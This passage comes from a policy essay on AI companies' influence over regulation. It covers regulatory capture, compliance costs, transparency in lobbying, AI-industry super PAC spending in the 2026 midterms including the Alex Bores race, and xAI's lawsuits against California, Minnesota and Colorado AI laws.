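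Deciding what counted was difficult too. Two researchers labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but a different team might well have reached a different total.

Even with perfect labels, we could not tell how often companies succeed, because some attempts are never reported. Suppose companies try to weaken 100 provisions and succeed with 20. Journalists hear about 25 of the attempts, including 15 of the successes, because those caused a scandal. A reader would conclude that companies succeed 60% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. If most successes had happened quietly and only two were among the 25 reported attempts, the reader would conclude that the rate is 8%.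 Measuring the true rate would require knowing about the unreported attempts and what the law would have said if the company had not lobbied.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results don't show how it affects regulation. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but supporting that conclusion would require evidence about laws and enforcement.

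A more direct method is to compare what companies ask for with what the final rules contain. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, perhaps to prepare for a lawsuit. But Tran and colleagues also cite research by Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies of public comments can't settle how much influence companies have, because they leave out private meetings and anything companies achieved before the agency published its draft.

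### Rules that only large companies can afford

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced the opposite accusation, that they wanted too much regulation. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and independent audits. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to letting outside evaluators work in its offices too.

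David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, who now chairs a presidential advisory council, replied on X that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). If they demanded their preferred rules first, he wrote, this would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". He accused them of wanting friendly evaluators to police competitors who weren't even at the frontier. Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers instead of a system of government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

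Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related criticism. He did not want a small group of Silicon Valley companies left in charge of AI safety (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Gomez accepts that the risks are real, and wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. He objects more to who would control the rules than to what they would cost. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a similar view from the political left.

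Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the argument about cost most clearly. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so a large company can easily pay for it and a startup can't. Liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does. The article also cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years.

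The table uses invented numbers to show how this would work. Every developer must spend $20 million a year on tests and audits and can expect to pay damages worth 0.2% of its revenue.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $500 million | $40 million |
| Cost of tests and audits | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| That cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 4% | 50% |
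| Expected damages | $40 million | $1 million | $80,000 |

The audits would barely affect the large developer, but the startup would probably close or sell itself to a bigger company. If the law also removed liability in return for the audits, the large developer would end up $20 million better off and the startup almost $20 million worse off. This gives a large company a reason to prefer audits to lawsuits even if it doesn't care about safety.

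But the strength of this accusation depends on whom the rule covers. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the table would pay nothing for one. Training a frontier model is also expensive anyway. If it costs $1 billion, a $20 million audit adds 2%. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The accusation is therefore strongest against rules that cover small or cheap models, including the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

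The part about liability doesn't fit every proposal either, since OpenAI's June plan would keep developers liable for severe harms. The table's damages are averages, and a single catastrophe could cost a startup far more than it owns, leaving victims without full compensation. Liability alone is therefore a poor substitute for testing in advance.

### How to recognize sincere advocacy

Companies can weaken rules and keep out competitors at the same time. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does. Only its competitors would then have to spend money to comply. But a sincere company might support the same law because it thinks its practices are good and wants others to adopt them.

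The amendments a company asks for may be the best evidence of its motives. A company that wants weak rules will try to limit regulators' powers and raise the level of danger at which they may act, even when this leaves the public much less protected. If it wants to keep out competitors, it will try to extend the rules to models that pose little risk, and will oppose exempting them or paying for their testing with public money. A sincere company should be willing to bear costs itself and spare harmless competitors. By this standard, the high threshold for stopping a model in Anthropic's leaked bill looks like an attempt to weaken the rules. Amodei's June proposal to test only the largest models is evidence against the charge that he wants to burden startups.

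It also helps to know whether a company's position changes with its commercial interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Amodei of seeking rules that would strangle new companies, but notes that he asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023. Anthropic was much smaller then, so he probably didn't invent the idea to protect its present lead. But even then, it could afford audits more easily than most startups. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially any about how a rule would affect competitors.

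Sacks proposes his own test, that sincere companies would slow down without asking for anything. This test is unfair because a company could sincerely believe in slowing down and still fear that less careful rivals would overtake it. People's judgments of sincerity also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who believes this will see almost any costly rule as an attempt to gain an advantage.

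A company's motives affect how much legislators should trust what it tells them, but they can't settle whether capture has occurred, since a selfish company may ask for a good law and a sincere one for a bad law. If researchers with no financial ties to the industry support the same rule for the same reasons, legislators need to rely less on the company's word. Sacks considers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to provide this independent support.

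### Saying the same thing in public and in private

Some researchers have argued that governments should exclude food and drink companies from making public health policy because the companies' lobbying undermines it. In *Deliberative Lobbying* (2016), Lock and Seele defend a role for companies, but on stricter terms. A company's lobbying must at least not contradict the social responsibilities it claims to accept. They also want lobbying to aim at solving public problems through discourse, transparency and accountability. An AI company would then have to give reasons that others can challenge, disclose what it asks for, and answer for any difference between its requests and its public statements.

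OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is a useful test case. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials for lighter rules. In a paper it sent those officials in September 2022, which *Time* obtained, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then one of its main models, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

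The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can want licenses for the most powerful models without wanting strict rules for every general-purpose model, and GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems Altman was worried about in 2023. OpenAI gave reasons in the paper, so it did reasonably well on discourse, at least with the officials who read it. But it failed on transparency, because the public learned about the paper only through a freedom of information request. That also made accountability impossible while officials were considering the paper, because nobody outside could ask OpenAI why the law should treat its models so gently, or offer the officials a reply.

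Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, so OpenAI was hardly unusual. Anthropic's bill of October 2026 also reached the public through a leak. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 was more transparent, since the company published it and anyone could criticize it.

A company can fail this test without capturing policymakers, for example by lobbying in secret for a law that turns out to serve the public well. A company that passes can still have far too much influence, because even if companies published every request they made, they would still employ most of the lobbyists. Bitonti, in *From Transparency to Deliberation*, argues that disclosure alone does little about unequal power. He proposes that policymakers keep a register of everyone with an interest in a decision, hear them on a common platform, and explain how the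 discussion affected the result. Policymakers would still make the final decision.

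## Does paying for election campaigns defeat the claim?

Campaign donors can affect which legislators voters choose, while lobbyists deal with those already elected. The winners may also behave differently if they expect the same donors to help or attack them in the next election. In the 2026 midterm elections, two rival networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry spent about $117 million in total. How this spending affects a company's claim to help shape the rules depends partly on whose money it was.

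### Company money and personal money

The super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of state laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* lists $50 million from the firm and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* instead attributes the $50 million to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Los Angeles Times links $100 million to the firm, but this probably includes pledges, since *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC had received only $75.8 million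 from all its donors by the end of June.

The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. It has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said neither gift could go towards influencing any candidate's election. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to one of the super PACs, which can spend it on elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

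Of the frontier developers, Meta used company money most directly. It put $65 million into super PACs active in state elections, though The Daily Beast reports that Meta later got $25 million back.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz or its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | An investor in OpenAI |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
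| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's, but not for electing candidates |
| Dario Amodei | A Public First super PAC | $1 million | Personal |
| Meta | Super PACs for state elections | $65 million, less $25 million refunded | The company's |

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It describes the Brockmans' gifts as personal and adds that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future or have any visibility into its operations. Transformer found that this account omitted the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the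 corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved.

Leamer may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. Even so, the difference between the two was apparently unclear to someone who helped spend it. The difference still means something, because a president's gift doesn't commit the company or its employees. Fearn reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network that Brockman backs.

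Anthropic's February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) didn't mention that its donation couldn't be used to influence elections, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. So Anthropic may have restricted the money for legal reasons rather than out of respect for voters.

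The restriction may also be weaker than it seems. A nonprofit like Public First Action may spend money on elections as long as this isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Suppose other donors give it $40 million. With only that money, it could spend almost $20 million on elections. If Anthropic adds $40 million for public education, the nonprofit could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections and stay within the limit. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this, but a restricted gift can indirectly increase campaign spending. Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. One of the group's ads said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Tax law may not treat that as campaigning, because the ad doesn't tell anyone how to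 vote.

### The Alex Bores race

The two networks fought their biggest battle over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Democrats nearly always win that seat, so the primary would in effect decide the election.

Leading the Future began to oppose Bores in November. One early ad said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Others attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores replied that he had quit because of that work, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the network had spent $1.1 million against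 him by February, when Public First entered the race with $450,000 in support of him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) puts the spending by mid-June at $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him. On June 23 he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to $29 million, mostly because they cover different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for two networks. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic super PAC spent a little over $13 million for him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives $27 million, which includes two other groups that supported Bores. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto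 billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC, backed by AI workers and people from the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million.

WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives higher figures of $23 million for the two networks and over $29 million for all AI and tech groups. Both are consistent with a later Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV Profit, that put Public First's spending on Bores at $15 million instead of $13 million. None of these reports explains the extra $2 million. Some totals also leave out Guardrails Alliance, which spent at least $285,000 on late ads for Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*.

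The $8 million that Leading the Future spent on attacks may not explain Bores's loss, because he was the underdog from the start. New York's governor and the retiring congressman both endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Together with the attacks, that brought outside money against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores. Transformer also reports that Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national attention and may have helped him as much as they hurt him.

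Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the network didn't attack him, and it endorsed the law around the time of the primary. Opposition to the law is therefore a poor explanation for spending $8 million against its author. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech trade group, gives a better explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He thinks Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted them to know it would support anyone who did. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. But if the race led a legislator in another state to quietly drop a bill, a count of wins and losses would not show it.

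### What do 41 wins out of 48 prove?

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed (85%) won seats in Congress, with two of its races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won.

Such rates are weak evidence of influence, because donors like to back people who are going to win anyway. A former Democratic campaign official told Fortune (2026), "The money followed the polling." Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. The network could then expect about 43 wins even if its money had no effect. A group that chose harder races would have a worse record, even if it changed more results.

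White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. AI and crypto groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve decided by the next morning. Across the twelve, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a single Senate race in Ohio. Three of the nine defeats involved no AI money, and in four others the AI money came from a conservative group outside the Leading the Future and Public First networks. White's count is good evidence that tech money can't reliably win close races, but it doesn't measure how well those two networks did.

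Leading the Future has a short record in close general elections. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state her party usually wins easily. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group also spent more than $500,000 each on losing House candidates in Montana and North Carolina. In Florida, it supported a Democratic congressman who kept a hotly contested seat.

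Money spent on a safe seat can still affect who wins it, because the primary often decides the seat. According to Sledge, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina, who won her primary so narrowly that the money could have made the difference. In a Montana primary, a candidate who faced $877,000 in ads for his opponent complained that he "got crushed", but he lost by 30 points and might well have lost without the ads. To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare primaries that were similar in everything except the spending.

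### Unequal money

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues that the spending drowns out ordinary voters. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it estimates that AI developers, investors and executives gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The group's argument is based on political equality, as is the earlier objection that companies should not have a second vote.

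Separating company money from personal money doesn't weaken the argument, since an ordinary voter can't match Brockman's $25 million or Meta's $65 million. Amodei's $1 million is much smaller but still far beyond most people's means. The argument even applies to Anthropic's gifts for public education, because very few citizens can spend $40 million explaining their views.

Defenders can reply that each voter still has one vote and may ignore the ads, as many did in November. But before anyone votes, money also affects which candidates can afford to run and which issues they talk about. A better reply is that the argument isn't specific to AI. Bloomberg's support for Lasher was just as unequal, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as both AI networks together. That makes AI donors part of a wider problem but doesn't excuse them. It also means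 that a critic who objects to Brockman's money on grounds of equality should object to Larsen's.

### Ads that never mention AI

Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only by keeping its purpose secret. An election ad fails this test, often called a publicity test, if it would not work on viewers who knew who had paid for it and why.

Many of the AI networks' ads would probably do badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported in February that Leading the Future planned to talk about whatever would move voters, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Its ads called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Public First did the same in Utah, where its ad for Representative Celeste Maloy quoted Trump's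 praise of her. Matt Sledge, a reporter who follows this spending, told The Intercept (2026) that voters aren't interested in electing friends of the AI industry, so its super PACs run ads about something else, and the winners remember who paid.

The donors can answer that ads are supposed to address what voters care about, and Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. Leading the Future is also open about its general aims, since its website says it wants to elect "pro-AI candidates". This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but few people look up a super PAC's website after seeing an ad, and they can't learn its aims from a name like Jobs and Democracy PAC. The Bores race also suggests that ads affect voters differently when the sponsor's aims are known. Bores said it only helped him that voters knew the AI industry opposed him because he would regulate it.

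The test applies to individual ads, not to everything a network does. Public First's main ad for Bores passes because it praised him for writing an AI safety law. Leading the Future's ad about a patchwork of state rules also passes because it gave the network's real objection. The ads about Palantir fail because a group with a Palantir founder among its donors was unlikely to be worried about Palantir's government contracts.

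The same test applies to the companies' own conduct. OpenAI said in June that political groups should be honest about whom they represent. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. OpenAI didn't run those accounts and can't be blamed for them, but its president had paid for the wider network. Anthropic let the public go on believing that its money was available for elections. According to Transformer, this probably helped Public First look like a serious opponent without Anthropic paying for any election ads.

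### Choosing one's own regulators

AI donors also have a conflict of interest, because they help choose the people who will regulate them. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that Public First was running ads for two of the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, Foushee and Gottheimer. Here the conflict is on the side that wants stricter rules, because Anthropic has a stake in how strict they are and whom they cover.

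Courts take such conflicts seriously when judges are involved. In the early 2000s, the chief executive of Massey, a coal company, spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict against it. The judge later voted to overturn the verdict. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have stepped aside from the case. The executive had spent his own money, but the Court still treated the spending as a reason to doubt the judge's neutrality. By analogy, calling Brockman's gifts personal doesn't remove the conflict, since he runs a company that the new Congress may regulate.

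The analogy is limited because we expect judges to be neutral, while legislators may openly favor the people who elected them. Farmers, for example, vote for the politicians who set farm policy. But a farmer has only one vote and can't spend $8 million to remove a legislator. Legislators also don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. As Hall and Deardorff found with lobbying, groups mostly help politicians who already agree with them, so agreement between a politician and a donor doesn't prove that the donor bought the politician's position.

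Campaign money may influence members of Congress more through fear than through gratitude. Before the midterms, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared that AI donors would copy Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that had spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The November results probably weakened that threat. Brown won another seat despite even more crypto spending against him, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, now expects members of Congress to worry more about voters than about AI money.

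Donors who want to block a law also need to win over fewer legislators than donors who want to pass one. A bill has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a fairly small number of senators who support the donors or fear them could be enough to stop it. This favors Leading the Future over Public First, even if both have equally good access.

### Free speech and *Citizens United*

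The law favors the donors. In *Citizens United*, which freed corporations to spend independently on elections, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may limit political speech to prevent corruption. But it held that spending not coordinated with a candidate doesn't corrupt, because the spender and the candidate have made no deal. It also held that the government may not restrict speech to make political influence more equal. Soon afterwards, an appeals court ruled that groups that only spend independently could accept unlimited donations, which made super PACs possible. By Public Citizen's count, corporations have since spent $1.58 billion on federal elections, nearly a third of it in the 2026 cycle.

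The ruling has good reasons behind it. A government that could decide which companies may criticize a candidate might silence the ones it dislikes. AI companies have reason to worry about this, since the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models in June without explaining its criteria. Campaign spending can also inform voters, and those in Manhattan probably heard more about AI safety laws because of the two networks.

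But buying an ad can give legislators a reason not to let a company help write a bill, even though the company has the right to buy it. The Court also defines corruption narrowly. A super PAC and a legislator can understand each other without making a deal, especially after the super PAC has campaigned against someone else as a warning.

In *Citizens United*, the Court also upheld disclosure rules, partly because voters can judge a message better when they know who is speaking. That is hard to know when ads come from super PACs with bland names or nonprofits with secret donors. Donors who rely on the case as a moral defense, and not only a legal one, should therefore be willing to name themselves and state their aims.

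### Paying to offset a rival

Anthropic's main defense of its gifts is that the other side was already spending. It said in February that "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose AI safeguards, and that it didn't want to stay out of the debate. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called Leading the Future the "forcing function" for his group. If one side can spend $100 million and nobody responds, politicians will hear mostly from that side. A company that thinks this is dangerous has a reason to pay for a response, even if it would prefer elections without such money.

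Leading the Future could make a similar argument. Kovacevich says its founders were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He may be right about their motives, but publicly supporting a bill is a normal part of petitioning, and a fund to defeat candidates goes much further. Spending can also escalate when each side thinks it is only responding to the other. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group raised $20 million in ten days around the Bores vote. Its organizers attributed the donations to anger at the other network's spending.

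A real counterweight should be about as large as the spending it offsets and should go to the same races. Public First has a reasonable case on size. It ended up spending somewhat more than Leading the Future, but its rival had announced $140 million in commitments, and Public First couldn't know that much of this would go unspent. Its case is much weaker on where the money went, because the Los Angeles Times found that the two networks had mostly avoided each other's races, with Bores's race as the one big exception. When Public First paid for ads in a race that Leading the Future had left alone, it was gaining influence over one more legislator without offsetting any of its rival's spending there.

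The two networks also don't balance each other on every issue. They disagree about regulation, but Bloomberg describes both as promoters of AI that get most of their money from the tech industry. A voter who wants no new data centers, or who mainly fears for their job, can't count on either network to represent them. Anthropic's version of the argument is therefore strongest for public replies to its rivals' claims, which its restricted gifts could pay for, and weakest for ads about Trump's opinion of a Utah congresswoman.

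### Does it matter who lost, or who wanted stricter rules?

If voters elect the candidate whom the donors opposed, the donors have done less damage to the input legitimacy of the laws Congress then passes. Public pressure can also change a donor's plans. Brockman canceled a second gift of $25 million in September. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which he wrote that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. But even when donors lose, they have still tried to gain unequal influence, and a failed attack can scare other politicians. A company also can't cite its candidates' defeat as evidence of its own restraint.

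Asking for stricter rules is a better defense, because a company that asks for limits on itself has a less obvious conflict of interest. In February, Anthropic said its proposals would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and cover only the most powerful models. Most voters also want more safeguards, so spending to support them is less likely to push policy away from what the public wants. But if the public already agrees, the company has less need to spend. Carson has said Public First can manage with less money than its rival because public opinion is on its side.

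Public support for a position also doesn't give Anthropic the right to decide who should advocate for it in Congress. Voters who want strict AI rules may still prefer Lasher to Bores, as many evidently did. "Stricter" rules could also mean many different laws. A legislator who won a close primary because of Public First's support might find it harder to reject the high threshold in Anthropic's leaked bill, even though many safety advocates think the bill is too weak.

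Paying for campaigns therefore doesn't defeat every part of a company's claim. A donor may still petition Congress, and a test result about a dangerous model is just as useful even if the company's founder gave money to a super PAC. Legislators should check such evidence more carefully, but they shouldn't ignore it. The damage is greatest to co-drafting and rule-making, which are acceptable only if legislators feel free to rewrite or reject what the company gives them. Meta has damaged its claim most in the states where its super PACs were active. In Congress, Brockman's donations make the problem worse for OpenAI than the company's own accounts suggest, and Anthropic has a smaller but real problem. Members whom either network helped or attacked could reduce the problem by leaving the first draft to someone else. They may find that difficult, because Leading the Future has said it will spend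 again in 2028.

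## Can a company sue over a rule and still help to write it?

A company that can't stop a law in the legislature, or help elect people who will repeal it, can still challenge it in court. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts. Legislators might suspect a company of bad faith if it challenges one rule in court while offering to help draft the next, but whether they should depends on what the company wants from the court.

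### Why let companies sue at all?

Courts let anyone contest state power, including people who lost the vote. This is the kind of check Pettit wants against domination. A lawsuit is also more open than most lobbying, because the company has to state its objections in public, the government replies, and a judge gives reasons that anyone can read.

A company also has no duty to obey an unlawful rule. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1886 that an unconstitutional act "imposes no duties". A company that sues lets a judge decide whether the rule is unconstitutional, instead of deciding for itself by quietly ignoring it. Lawsuits can also protect people from other companies. A coal executive brought the suit that led to *Carter Coal*, which stopped coal producers from setting terms for their rivals.

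The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and that elected legislators rather than judges should settle such disagreements. His argument applies equally to citizens and companies that challenge a law. A worry more specific to companies is that they can withstand losing a case. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that organizations that are often in court have a lasting advantage over people who go to court only once. They can settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fight those that might set a good one.

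A company can profit from a lawsuit it expects to lose. Suppose a rule costs it $30 million a year. A lawsuit costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of winning a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement until the court decides the case. If the decision takes two years, the injunction saves $60 million, so the lawsuit saves $6 million on average, twice its cost. The state must also pay lawyers, and may agree to weaken the rule to end the expense.

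### Four kinds of lawsuit

These arguments apply to different kinds of lawsuit. The table gives a test question for each kind, and a "yes" suggests that a case belongs to it.

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Defending the company's own rights | Has the government singled out this company, and would a win leave everyone else's duties as they were? |
| Challenging a rule's validity | Does the company name a legal defect, support its claim with facts and seek an early ruling? |
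| Using cost and delay as the aim | Would the lawsuit be pointless if a court could decide it today for free? |
| Using legal process against critics | Does the company demand things from critics that it wouldn't demand from equally useful witnesses who had never criticized it? |

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, so they have to judge from its conduct, and a single case can fit more than one kind.

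### xAI against California and Minnesota

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI published a short disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. xAI argued that full compliance would force it to speak and destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was too vague to follow.

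In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had described trade secrets in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unusual. On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial information, so the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

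xAI appealed. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the appeals judges seemed skeptical at the hearing on November 18, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. The trial court has paused its proceedings until they do, but developers still have to publish the summaries.

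xAI's case looks mainly like a challenge to the law's validity. It names specific legal defects, and a judge took one of them seriously. It does less well on facts, and worse on timing, since xAI waited fifteen months. Companies do have an excuse for some waiting, because a court may dismiss a challenge that comes before there is any real threat of enforcement. So far the case hasn't delayed the law at all, which makes it a poor example of delay, whatever xAI intended.

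xAI's lawsuit could also set a precedent that endangers other AI laws. The company wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state needs a compelling reason for a law and has to fit the law closely to that reason. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling could threaten the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which also rely on disclosure. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, adds that repeated requests for injunctions could leave such laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably", though he expects California to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speech against the government, also sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure can break the companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

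CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. This suggests the duty is manageable, but it doesn't prove the law is valid. The two companies would also benefit if xAI won, without paying for the lawsuit.

Timing mattered more in Minnesota, which banned "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to images of people. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge denied xAI an emergency order and then, in September, a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue after the governor signed the ban. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech argument, and xAI appealed the same day.

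Penalizing late challenges is a sensible defense against delay. A company that really wants to know whether a law is valid has every reason to ask early, because a last-minute request leaves the judge little time to examine the law. California also complained in December that Meta, TikTok and Google had waited too long to challenge a social media law due to take effect on January 1 (Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

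### Did xAI wear down Colorado's law?

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination and disclose how they did so. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* summarizes xAI's main claims. xAI said the law would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to retrain or constrain its model, Grok, to express the state's view of fairness. It also said Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

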